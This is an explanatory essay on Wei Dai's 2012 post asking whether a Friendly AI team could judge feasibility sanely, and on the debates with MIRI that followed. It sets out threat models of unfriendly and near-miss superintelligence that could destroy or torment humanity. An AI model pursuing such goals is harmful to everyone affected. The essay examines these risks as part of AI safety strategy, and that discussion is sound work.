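# Wei Dai's "How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?"

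## The plan to build Friendly AI and the question Dai asked

Wei Dai's *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* is a four-paragraph post published on 16 May 2012 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and the long-run effects of artificial intelligence. At the time, the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit, hoped to assemble a team of researchers to design a superintelligent machine with goals that are good for humanity. Like many of the institute's critics, Dai doubted that this could work. In the post, Dai asks a narrower question. If the team's first task is only to find out whether the plan is possible and safe, can anyone trust the team to get that answer right?

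Most of the vocabulary comes from the institute and its circle. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A Friendly AI (FAI) is a superintelligent AI designed to have goals that lead to good outcomes for humanity. An Unfriendly AI (UFAI) is a superintelligent AI whose goals lead to disaster, whether or not its makers meant harm. Many people in the debate expected an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability as AI systems improve themselves or their successors. If that happens, nobody may get a second chance to set the first system's goals, so the institute wanted to settle them in advance. "The Singularity" loosely means the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence by any route.

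### The institute and its critics

The aim was more than a decade old by 2012. The Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a near-book-length work by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, set out the idea as background to guidelines for AI developers. Yudkowsky later proposed that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on it. The institute (SIAI or SI in the old threads, and MIRI after it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013) came to want to do more than write guidelines. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a June 2012 post in a series on what donations could do about AI risk, describes hosting a development team at the institute as a key part of its strategy.

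According to the post, recruits would also need mathematical ability at about the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medalist, because the work would require a lot of new mathematics. They would have to be trustworthy, altruistic, determined, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. The number of people on Earth who met all these conditions might be close to zero, so the institute would have to develop its own candidates. It would find mathematicians, train them in rationality and AI risk, keep those who became committed, and try out the best for three months. The institute had less than a million dollars a year, and in the same post it listed hiring a professional bookkeeper among its current improvements.

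Five days before Dai's post, the institute had received its most prominent outside criticism. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) wrote that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly argued, and that the work might even raise the risk of an AI catastrophe. Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the institute's structure and staff as well as its theory. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012), one of several posts that split the essay up for discussion, covers his section on whether this was the kind of organization to bet on. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past organizational competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered by the institute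 in writing. Karnofsky counted that candour in the institute's favour.

Dai's post does not mention Karnofsky, and Dai was a different sort of critic. He had been thinking about the institute's plans for years and shared most of its fears. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, which runs from the cypherpunk mailing lists of the 1990s to LessWrong, includes a 2004 mailing-list message titled "SIAI's direction". It also lists Crypto++, a library of encryption code; b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital cash that the bitcoin white paper later cited; and a 2009 post that introduced what became updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice.

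### The argument, step by step

The post begins from a position Dai had defended ten months earlier. In *Some thoughts on singularity strategies* (2011), Dai reasoned that there must be some minimum level of intelligence below which people have a negligible chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seem at best barely clever enough to build an unfriendly one. It would be surprising if the two thresholds fell in the same place, and since a Friendly AI has to meet every requirement of a superintelligence and then some, its threshold is presumably the higher. Dai added that the risk of building a UFAI by accident, plotted against the builders' intelligence, should look like an upside-down U. Dull builders produce nothing, and brilliant ones see the danger and avoid it. The people in between are able to build the machine and unable to aim it, and Dai's fear was that the best human researchers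 are in that group. On this view an attempt at FAI is unlikely to succeed and fairly likely to do harm, so people who want a good Singularity should pursue it by other means. (Dai favoured intelligence amplification, or IA: making people more intelligent by biological means or by running human minds as software.)

Dai said at the time that this was only an informed hunch, so one possible reply is that it is too early to decide. The best current estimate may be that building FAI raises the risk, but current estimates are poor, and there is a reasonable chance that further work would overturn this one. On this view, somebody should seriously investigate Yudkowsky's design and its rivals before deciding whether to go ahead. Dai understood this to be the standard view inside the institute, with the possible exception of Yudkowsky, and wondered why nobody there had offered it in answer to the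 earlier post. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, later did. The June post on recruitment takes a similar position. Its author did not think it obvious that the institute should eventually host an FAI team, but thought that building toward one was worthwhile either way.

Dai writes that the reply "makes sense to me" but has one concern, that the investigation is itself risky if the people who carry it out are not fully rational.

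Research on Friendly AI can itself be dangerous, because much of what a team must learn in order to judge a Friendly design would help anyone build an AGI of any kind. The institute acknowledged this in its list of recruits, explaining that it wanted trustworthy people because most FAI work is work on AI architectures, which could become more dangerous in less careful hands. To one commenter on Dai's 2011 post, metaethics, the study of what moral claims and values are rather than which ones are right, seemed useful only for Friendly AI. Logical uncertainty, the study of how to reason about mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted, seemed equally useful for any kind of AGI. The commenter doubted that researchers could keep results on topics like logical uncertainty secret for long.

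The people who judged the design would also be the people who hoped to build it. Dai explained in the comments that the "feasibility team" would probably just be an FAI research team told to keep re-evaluating feasibility and safety as it worked. The name referred only to the team's most important aim at the start.

### Four ways for the team to go wrong

Dai lists four failures in a single sentence, without examples. The cases below are invented.

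The first is overconfidence. Suppose the argument that a design is safe depends on twenty independent assumptions, and the team is 99% sure of each. The whole argument then has about an 82% chance of holding. But if these researchers, like many clever people, are right only 95% of the time when they feel 99% sure, the chance is about 36%. Small errors in each judgement can therefore leave the team believing in a design that will probably fail.

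Dai's next concern is sunk costs. Suppose a team spends six years on a theory of how a machine can rewrite its own code and keep its goals. In the seventh year, a member proves that the theory fails for the kind of machine they would have to build. A new group that had the proof from the start would drop the approach, but this team spends two more years trying to patch the theory because stopping would mean the six years were wasted. Dai places the danger in the feasibility study itself, because the theory the team develops to find out whether to continue becomes a reason to continue. A study thorough enough to settle that question also takes long enough for the team to become attached to the theory.

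Status and identity can also bias a researcher against concluding that FAI is infeasible. A young mathematician who turned down an academic post to join the team might have colleagues for friends and be known to strangers at conferences as one of the few people trying to make superintelligence safe. That conclusion would leave her with notes she cannot publish. She could avoid it without lying, just by finding the objections a little less convincing than she otherwise would. Even a new recruit with no sunk costs can have this problem. The institute's recruitment criteria may have made it worse. One commenter on Dai's post saw a tension between choosing people who understand FAI deeply and choosing people who won't grow attached to being FAI researchers. Another commenter, on the institute's recruitment post, objected to the requirement that recruits be "deeply committed", arguing that a highly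 rational person would think AI risk was probably the best thing to work on but would stay ready to drop it. That commenter preferred recruits who strongly suspect that every idea has flaws.

The last failure can happen even when a team reaches the right answer. Suppose nine researchers vote seven to two to give up. The two think their colleagues have lost their nerve, so they leave, find an investor and start an AGI company using what they learned on the project. This can happen even if most of the team is sensible. If each member of a team of ten has a 5% chance of doing this, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The institute had worried about a similar risk, that a hedge fund or Google might hire away members with potentially dangerous knowledge, and its remedy was to recruit for commitment. But Dai's defectors leave out of conviction, which commitment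 to the mission wouldn't prevent and could easily cause.

### When an investigation is worth the risk

Dai ends by asking how rational such a team is likely to be, and whether that is rational enough for the benefits to outweigh the downsides. Dai gives no estimate and admits to having few good ideas about how to make one. A simple model shows what an estimate would have to include. The model and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Dai.

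Let *p* be the chance that a safe design is feasible, and *t* the chance that the team recognises this if it is true. Let *G* be the gain from a successful Friendly AI. If no safe design is feasible, let *f* be the chance that the team goes ahead by mistake, and *L* the loss when it does. Finally, let *c* be the harm that the investigation causes whatever its verdict, through leaks, defectors and effort that other projects needed. Taking the choice not to investigate as zero, the investigation is worth it if

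*p·t·G* − (1 − *p*)·*f·L* − *c* > 0

Solving for *f* gives the highest rate of mistaken go-aheads that one can tolerate:

*f* < (*p·t·G* − *c*) / ((1 − *p*)·*L*)

A pessimist about feasibility who thinks well of the team might set *p* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.8, with *G* and *L* both at 100 and *c* at 2. The expected gain is then 8, or 6 after subtracting the fixed harm, and the expected loss is 90 times *f*. For the project to do net good, *f* must stay below 6/90, or about 6.7%. This means that when no safe design exists, the team must recognize this more than fourteen times out of fifteen, despite any pull from its pride and past work. If *c* is 8 or more, no value of *f* is low enough, because leaks, defectors and diverted effort would cancel the whole expected gain even if the team never approved an unsound design.

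Overconfidence, sunk costs and attachment all raise *f*, while the defectors count towards *c*, so a remedy that improves judgement about the design lowers *f* but barely changes *c*. A team that trains itself to distrust every promising result will also lower *t* along with *f*. If *t* falls to 0.2 in this example, the expected gain is only 2, and the fixed harm cancels all of it.

Even at the break-even point, the team's approval would be weak evidence that a design is safe. The team approves a sound design with probability 0.08 and an unsound one with probability 0.06, so about 43% of its approvals are mistakes. At *f* = 20%, nearly 70% of its approvals are mistakes.

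Setting *L* = *G* probably favors the investigators. Dai argued in the comments in 2013 that a near-miss AI, whose goals are almost right, could be worse than one that is indifferent to people, since a small error in describing human values might produce a machine that cares about humans in a horrible way. FAI researchers are the people most likely to come that close. Doubling *L* to 200 halves the tolerable *f*, to 3.3%. In the other direction, someone who puts *p* at 0.3 can tolerate an *f* of about 31%, so a disagreement about the team's sanity may be a disagreement about how hard the problem is. Nobody can look any of these numbers up. The obvious way to estimate *f* is the outside view, a forecast from how similar past efforts turned out, but no earlier team had judged the design of a superintelligence, and people will differ over which efforts count as similar.

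### The same doubt about the critics

Three months later, on 13 August 2012, Dai considered in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* whether the institute's critics, like its researchers, might reason badly because of who they are. The critics agreed that the institute should not form a team to build FAI, but on little else. Some wanted work on computer security and others on laws and institutions. Some favoured uploading (running human minds as software), IA, AI that answers questions without acting on its own, or mainstream academic AGI research. A few thought everyone should stop worrying about the Singularity. Dai noted that ideal reasoners are not supposed to disagree, so most of these proposals were probably due partly to their proponents' irrationality.

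Dai offered a diagnosis only of himself. He tended to start out too optimistic about a technology and grow more pessimistic as he learned the details, so he favoured whatever he had studied least. This had happened with the cypherpunk programme, which he gave up after inventing some key pieces of the technology it needed. He might prefer IA and uploading for the same reason. He concluded that he could trust none of the critics, including himself, and he did not think Yudkowsky and his colleagues were much better.

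One commenter answered with an example in which three critics each shortlist ten of 10,000 possible research topics. Each shortlist contains the right topic and nine random wrong ones, and each critic picks a favourite from the ten at random. The three lists together cover at most 28 topics, so a given wrong topic has only about a 0.3% chance of appearing on any of them, and all three critics will almost certainly reject it. Yet the chance that all three choose the right topic as their favourite is one in a thousand. Critics can therefore disagree about which topic is best and still be right that a particular topic is bad.

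Dai replied that human answers to the question seemed too noisy to use, and that he had never meant the critics' disagreement to vindicate FAI. The critics differed even over whether a given approach would help, hurt or do nothing. The cryptographer Nick Szabo thought work on uploading was a waste of time, while David Dalrymple, another critic of FAI, was working on it. Szabo recommended computer security, which Dai thought was of little use. Averaging the answers would not help, because the errors probably come from shared biases that don't cancel, and anyone who tried to correct for the biases would be biased too.

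The commenter is right that disagreement over alternatives does not rescue a bad plan. But the arithmetic works only because the imaginary critics make their mistakes at random and never leave the right answer off the list. Dai's confession suggests how real critics could all err in the same direction. People on LessWrong had examined Friendly AI in more detail than any other proposal. If others shared Dai's habit of thinking best of whatever they had studied least, they would all have rated it too low compared with its rivals, and their agreement that it was a bad bet would be weaker evidence than a head count suggests.

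## Proposals for keeping a research team's errors in check

Most commenters accepted that a team could fail as Dai described, and looked for ways to manage the problem. An organization could choose better people, which requires a recruiter who can recognize them, or it could take people as they are and adopt rules that catch their mistakes. One commenter said they would vote for rules.

### Choosing better people

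One commenter objected that nobody really knew what "more rational" meant, because people differ in many mental habits and it was unclear which ones go together. Dai answered that the post had named specific biases. The commenter agreed that these mattered here but still wanted to know what else tends to come with them. The answer would help a recruiter, because a mathematician who drops a failed proof without regret may still be vain or overconfident, and nobody had a single test for all of these traits.

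Another commenter split rationality into parts that could vary separately: a person's best level, their average level, how often and how badly they lapse, how much their reasoning varies between settings, and whether their mistakes coincide with their colleagues'. A third commenter thought that a researcher who was perfectly rational 99% of the time but had occasional fits of rage might be more dangerous than a steadier colleague with a slightly lower average.

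Overconfidence spoils hundreds of small judgements, so a person's average sanity matters most there, but one bad week is enough for someone to leave with the team's notes. If a candidate has a serious lapse once every two years on average, there is about a 12% chance of one occurring during the institute's three-month trial, yet the team should expect three over a six-year project. A trial reveals even less about whether people's mistakes coincide, because that depends on the whole group. Ten excellent reasoners who all learned the subject from the same essays may all miss the same flaw. A recruiter who rejects people for being attached to the subject may also lose those who understand it best.

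### Judges, testers and opponents

The simplest rule is to keep the people who judge a design separate from the people who would build it. If the judges will leave the project whatever they conclude, a negative verdict won't hurt their careers. Dai agreed, but could not see any other benefit and thought there were probably better uses for the money. The commenter who had raised the idea replied that it might attract new money, because a donor who shared Karnofsky's fear that the work was dangerous might fund a separate feasibility study but refuse to fund a better building team.

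Separation is a fair answer to the concern about cost, but most of the other problems remain. The judges still spend years on a theory and come away with dangerous knowledge. They may also leave too early, since some flaws might appear only during construction.

Another commenter suggested employing people whose whole job is to find the team's mistakes, as in a group that wrote software for NASA, where testers and programmers had a semi-antagonistic relationship. Such testers can gain status by finding what the programmers missed, so the desire for status, which would distort a builder's judgement, improves theirs. But spacecraft software has a specification, and testers can run it on the ground as often as they like. A Friendly AI team has no specification of human values and can't switch on a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Tests would probably not distinguish a Friendly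 AI from one that another commenter imagined, which is Friendly unless it becomes all but certain that time-travelling aliens carried out the 9/11 attacks, in which case it destroys humanity.

A commenter who tried to lay out a full structure of sub-teams and testers met the same difficulty: it was unclear how testers could check the machine's handling of events that nobody had foreseen. The commenter's stopgap was to have the machine recognise such events and call for help. The plan also needed a team to oversee the other teams, testers for that team, and preferably someone to check those testers.

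One commenter thought that, for the feasibility study alone, it might be enough to split the researchers into two halves. One half would try to prove that a design can work and the other that it can't, possibly swapping sides midway. The swap is a good idea, since researchers who have argued both sides have less of an identity to protect. But somebody has to decide which side won, and that person needs the judgement the arrangement was supposed to supply. Assigned opponents can also raise only the objections they think of, and if both halves learned the field from the same teachers, they may all miss the fatal one. Another commenter argued that if two independent teams reached the same conclusion for the same reasons, this would be at least weak evidence that both were rational. The strength of that evidence depends on why they agree.

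### Independent teams and shared blind spots

One commenter explained the value of independent teams with a technique from publishing. Two proofreaders read the same book separately, and the publisher uses the overlap between their lists to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reader finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The first reader caught 12 of the second reader's 15, or 80%. If the first reader catches 80% of all the errors in the book, then 20 is 80% of the total, which gives

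20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Between them the readers found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different errors, so about 2 remain.

Suppose the book contains 10 more errors that neither reader ever notices, such as a misspelling both believe is correct. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate stays at 25, but the true total is 35 and the readers have missed 12. Two readers with exactly the same blind spots would produce identical lists even if errors remained, though the commenter said that identical lists would be strong evidence that none were left.

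Another commenter replied that separate teams do not make their mistakes independently, and quoted the abstract of a paper on software. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, asked whether it is better to write several ordinary versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote, or to put the effort into one excellent version. Voting seemed the obvious choice until an experiment published in 1986 cast doubt on it.

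In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

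*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Roughly half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with other students.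 One programmer is weak evidence, but this suggests that hiring experienced people may not solve the problem. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch the random slips, so the faults that remain tend to be ones many people share. If so, a research team that checks its work well should expect most of its remaining errors to be shared.

Hatton nevertheless concluded that several versions are significantly better than one, especially where failure is costly. The 1986 data partly support this. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a majority vote among three of the student programs failed on average about 19 times less often than a single program. With the same individual failure rates and no shared errors, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. In data from a second experiment, however, the gain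 ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold across conditions and tended to shrink as the programs became more reliable. Littlewood and his colleagues called Hatton's suggestion that several versions are always more cost-effective "not trustworthy", because nobody could tell in advance how closely the versions' errors would be linked.

The pattern is similar when AI systems write the programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more failed together on 429 tests, against 115 expected, but three-way voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and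 less than 30% when the same model had written every version. An institute that recruits from one online community and trains everybody in the same methods is probably closer to the single-model case.

All of this work used small programs with known right answers, so nobody should carry the ratios over to Friendly AI, but shared errors would matter there for the same reason. In the illustrative model of a feasibility study, the team could approve an unsound design at most 6.7% of the time. Suppose each of three teams makes this mistake 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, requiring all three to approve reduces the risk to less than 1%, well under the limit. But if half of that 20% comes from a misconception that all three share, they will still all approve an unsound design more than 10% of the time. Adding more teams with the same misconception would not bring the risk below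 10%.

### The cryptography contest

Dai's own suggestion was to copy the way cryptographers choose standard algorithms. Dozens of teams submit designs and attack one another's, and other researchers join in the attacks. This improves on parallel teams because the rivals have a reason to look for each other's blind spots. A cryptographer who is too attached to her own design to judge it fairly may still judge a competitor's well.

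A recent contest gives an idea of how much protection this offers. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for new digital signature schemes, which verify who sent a message, that could withstand quantum computers. Teams sent in 50 submissions, of which 40 became first-round candidates and 14 reached the second round (NIST, 2025). NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) included the scheme HAWK. Its security depended on how hard it is to recognise that two lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are the same shape seen in different ways. In the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson quoted NIST's view that these "relatively novel security assumptions" needed a more complete understanding.

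Two months later, the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with one researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Earlier work had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, and the model found one. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but a secure HAWK would be too inefficient to compete, and its designers withdrew it.

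The contest did its job, since the flaw was found before anyone deployed HAWK. But experts had reviewed the scheme for two years and missed it. According to the cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools, and too few people study such problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas recalls three or four earlier attacks that came very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. The reviewers had apparently been trying the right kinds of attack but had not taken them far enough. This problem would be worse in a Friendly AI contest, because far fewer people are qualified to take part.

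Cryptographers also have advantages that FAI researchers would lack. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. Without such a test, checking is slow even in cryptography. The same model took a week to find an attack on a reduced version of AES, a standard cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. An objection to a theory of human values can't be tested by running it. Dai returned to the comparison with cryptography in a 2025 warning about metaethics. Contestants must also publish their designs, which FAI researchers might not be able to do safely. HAWK's designers could withdraw it, but people who find a flaw in a working superintelligence may be unable to withdraw it.

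### Who gets funded first

Dai thought the contest was a good model, but expected that no FAI organization would have the people or money to run one. In 2013 he made a similar objection to every reasonable proposal in the thread, saying that they would all double the resources needed or multiply them several times, and would further slow FAI work relative to the work of people who did not care about Friendliness. One commenter suggested giving teams overlapping sections of the work instead of duplicating all of it, which would take fewer resources, though still more than having one team.

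In the illustrative model, using three teams instead of one might triple the fixed harm from 2 to 6, which would lower the tolerable rate of mistaken approvals from 6.7% to 2.2%. If all three teams must also agree before anyone goes ahead, and each independently recognises a sound design 80% of the time, they will approve only 51% of sound designs. The expected gain then drops to about 5, less than the fixed harm of 6, so the investigation is not worth it even if the teams never approve an unsound design.

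Another commenter described the race that might result. If funding for AI grows slowly, a team with few safeguards will be able to afford its project before a careful team can. It will also work faster because it has fewer constraints, so it will probably finish first.

The reply was that funding depends on what people believe. If AGI is several decades away and the cautious view is correct, that view will have time to become universally accepted. All well-funded teams will then use safeguards, and only cranks without money will work without them.

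The first commenter answered with a hypothetical timeline, using arbitrary dates. Researchers prove a theory of Friendly AI in 2050, and by 2070 everyone accepts it. In 2090 several governments can afford an AGI without safeguards, but none can afford a Friendly one until 2120. The commenter asked whether they would all wait thirty years when the first to act might control the world. The defender of the reply said they would, because everybody in this scenario knows that an unsafe AGI would kill its makers too. But a proof that one design is safe does not prove that every other design is deadly, and an AGI might serve its builders at everyone else's expense. A government that expected its own AGI to be safe without the proven design, or to serve it at others' expense, would still have a reason to hurry.

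So the reply works only if people agree that the danger is real and would reach the builders themselves before anyone is in a position to ignore it. Dai's question arises earlier, while people still dispute whether Friendly AI is feasible. At that stage, a funder who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to pay for three teams when one would do.

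## The institute's replies and the dispute over philosophical confidence

The institute could not pay for three teams or a cryptography-style contest, so its defenders had to argue that the research was worth doing with the small group it could afford. Dai answered most of their arguments, and during 2013 the dispute was increasingly about how sure anyone can be of a new philosophical idea.

### A team that can stop

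Dai feared that a team would be unable to give up. Carl Shulman replied that the ability to give up was one of the main reasons to have a small team. If everything else about the project went well, he expected its members to demand very high standards of proof, know their own limits and biases, and abandon any line of design they could not show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire".

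Yudkowsky had used the phrase about himself, describing the moment when he saw that his own plans for AGI could have ended in disaster and that he had to say he was not ready. He admitted that he had avoided changing his mind for the previous six years. So a committed researcher can stop without anyone forcing him to, though it may take a long time. Shulman's forecast also assumes a team that knows its own biases and will therefore stop when it should, but Dai had asked how to get such a team.

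In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai quoted Shulman's statement and considered what would happen if the team really did hold to such standards. A Friendly AI design depends on many philosophical assumptions, and Dai doubted that any team could establish them so firmly. An honest team would then always end up stopping, and Dai asked why anyone would aim for that result if they could foresee it. In the illustrative model of a feasibility study, the chance *t* that the team recognises a sound design would be close to zero, and the project would produce little except its fixed harm.

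### What the research was supposed to teach

Luke Muehlhauser replied in the comments on Dai's original post in 2013, more than a year after it appeared. He wrote that the institute was still years from recruiting a Friendly AI team, let alone building anything, and that he hoped the problem would become clearer with time. He asked whether Dai thought it mattered for current decisions. Dai said it did, because every reasonable safeguard required a lot of resources, Friendly AI involved hard problems that ordinary AGI did not, and nobody could quickly become confident in a set of new philosophical ideas. He concluded that the work was unlikely to succeed and would meanwhile bring AGI closer, leaving less time for other plans.

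Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He had always thought Friendly AI extremely hard, and he saw only a slim chance that a non-profit would build it before the rest of the world built AGI. He thought the institute's value probably lay elsewhere. But in the discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, one defender of the institute defined success as actually constructing a Friendly AI, and thought it would be very dangerous for the institute not to aim at that. Another commenter, replying to Dai's general argument, guessed that without early research humanity had a 97% chance of never solving the problem, and with it a 95% chance. On those figures, early research raises the chance of success from 3% to 5%, and that gain has to outweigh whatever danger the research adds.

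Even if the institute was unlikely to build the machine itself, Muehlhauser expected its technical work to help answer strategic questions, such as how hard the mathematics and the philosophy were, whether the problem was subtle or Google could do most of it, and which parts were dangerous enough to keep secret. He compared the institute to a new business, which at some point has to start building its product because no amount of prior analysis will teach it the same things. He also gave the example of molecular nanotechnology. People who work through its physical details find that "grey goo", machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything, is probably easier to prevent than some of the technology's other dangers, although from a distance it seems to be the main one.

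Dai asked what the institute had learned so far. "Very little," Muehlhauser said, since the work had only just begun. Dai thought that getting information this way took a lot of money and could do harm. The nanotechnology example supports Muehlhauser, because it is hard to see how anyone could have concluded that grey goo is unlikely without doing the physics. But working that out does not help anyone make grey goo, whereas Dai thought that work on Friendly AI would help people build AGI.

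### How to make everyone stop

Muehlhauser suspected Dai's real worry was that the institute would become locked into its mission. He did not believe even Yudkowsky was confident enough to attempt a Friendly AI despite mounting evidence that it would go badly wrong. Dai was less sure of Yudkowsky's rationality, but he worried more about the people the institute was drawing into the field.

The institute's workshops invited talented mathematicians to work on problems that it considered safe to discuss in public. In Dai's scenario, some of them would come to enjoy a problem for its own sake and carry on even if it turned out to help AGI in general. Others would find that their problem depended on an unsolved question about AI capabilities and switch to that. They would publish interesting papers that attracted people who cared only about the technical questions. Dai asked how the institute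 would get everyone to stop if it later decided that nobody should attempt Friendly AI.

This extends his fear of defectors to people who never joined the team. Shulman's small group might stop its work, but a university mathematician who had read its papers would have no reason to. Muehlhauser saw the point but did not answer it in the thread. He passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them discuss it in person, since Dai was about to visit. Dai agreed, but warned that the conversation might be one-sided because Yudkowsky was much better than he was at arguing in real time.

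One commenter thought that the institute's work on reflection, meaning how a system reasons about and modifies itself, was more useful for keeping a machine's goals stable than for making it intelligent. If so, the work would speed up AGI less than Dai feared. Dai acted on his concern. In a comment on another of his posts, *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, he said that he had turned down offers to co-author academic papers on updateless decision theory and had argued against their publication, though he would have liked to see his name and ideas in print. He expected this to slow AI progress a little, not to stop it. Yet he also agreed to attend one of the institute's workshops. When a commenter found this strange, Dai replied that he was human and had conflicting motives, and that he was very curious about where the participants would take decision theory.

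### Almost right may be worse than indifferent

Muehlhauser also argued, more simply, that somebody will probably build a superintelligence sooner or later, and he asked whether Dai wouldn't prefer one with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40.

Dai said this was not clear, because the extra effort might produce a near-miss AI. The paperclip maximizer, a standard example of an indifferent superintelligence, kills everyone to make paperclips from their atoms. That is a terrible outcome, but a machine that maximizes suffering would be far worse, because the suffering would continue. Dai thought such a machine's goals would be closer to good ones than the paperclip maximizer's are, because its goals and good ones both refer to the experiences of conscious beings. Dai did not claim to have invented the argument. One commenter had pictured the possible designs as a wide, flat plain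 of machines that kill everyone, with a tall, sharp peak for Friendly AI surrounded by a much deeper pit.

Whether extra safety effort helps depends on how bad a near miss would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 points of effort give a 2% chance of a Friendly AI and a 3% chance of a near-miss AI, and that the AI is otherwise indifferent. With 120 points of effort, the chances rise to 10% and 15%, increases of 8 and 12 percentage points. If a near miss is as much worse than an indifferent AI as a Friendly AI is better, the extra effort does harm on balance. If a near miss is only half that bad, the extra effort does good on balance. More safety work is clearly good only once the designers are most of the way through the range of effort where near misses are a serious risk, and nobody knew how wide that range was.

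Muehlhauser had come to accept the point in an earlier discussion, and used it as a reason for doing the research. He wanted to know how much an attempt at Friendly AI would raise the chance of a near miss, and thought that work toward Friendly AI would reveal more about this than any other kind of work. He repeated this in October 2013 at a meeting with Holden Karnofsky and two AI researchers, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). There he asked how machines worse than paperclip maximizers are distributed around the Friendly ones, and how much extra work it takes to get past them, questions he did not expect to answer "from a philosopher's chair".

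He may be right that there is no other way to find out. But then the people who want to measure the danger have to approach it and notice in time that they should turn back, which Dai doubted they could do. Dai preferred research that assumed from the start that people might have to use an imperfect AI to prevent something worse. Muehlhauser replied that Shulman had already spent a lot of time on this, and said he was happy for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, to pursue it.

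### Strategy that nobody had written down

Dai wanted the institute to draw people into strategy instead, because too few people worked on it and he saw no danger in having more. Muehlhauser pointed out that most of the institute's publications were about strategy and that it had paid Shulman for years to work mainly on that. But mathematics attracted more interest from academics, and he believed that good new strategic ideas were hard to buy because Yudkowsky, Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had already found most of the easy ones.

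Dai objected that he wrote strategic posts without much trouble and that readers liked them. Muehlhauser had the impression that the three insiders had already considered most of their content. He added that discussion at the institute's strategy meetings quickly reached arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for at least five years and that, as far as he knew, nobody had published.

Dai asked whether he was the only one who found it crazy that the world might go through the Singularity with two or three people having thought hard about how to make it go well. Muehlhauser said that Dai was "preaching to the choir". He had tried for two years to get the ideas written down, and had paid people to interview the insiders and write up notes, but these efforts mostly failed unless he did the writing himself. Everyone involved had other work that seemed more valuable at the time. Yudkowsky,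 for example, was writing a Harry Potter novel, which was now the most common answer when Muehlhauser asked useful new supporters how they had found the institute.

These reasons are ordinary and do not suggest bad faith, but they still bear on whether outsiders could trust the team. Dai pointed out that unpublished reasoning is not a good guide even for the institute, because nobody outside can check it. He also thought that Muehlhauser was discouraging newcomers by telling them how far behind the insiders they were, when they needed to catch up only with what was public to improve the public discussion.

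### The record of philosophy

In *Outside View(s)*, Dai argued mainly from philosophy's record. Philosophers have often made progress, but they have almost never agreed that an answer to a major problem is final. A Friendly AI design has to take a position on many such problems, explicitly or implicitly, and a superintelligence may then make those positions permanent. Yudkowsky himself had written that people should trust the outside view when problems resemble one another, optimism is common and unforeseen trouble is frequent. Dai invited readers to explain why that rule did not apply here.

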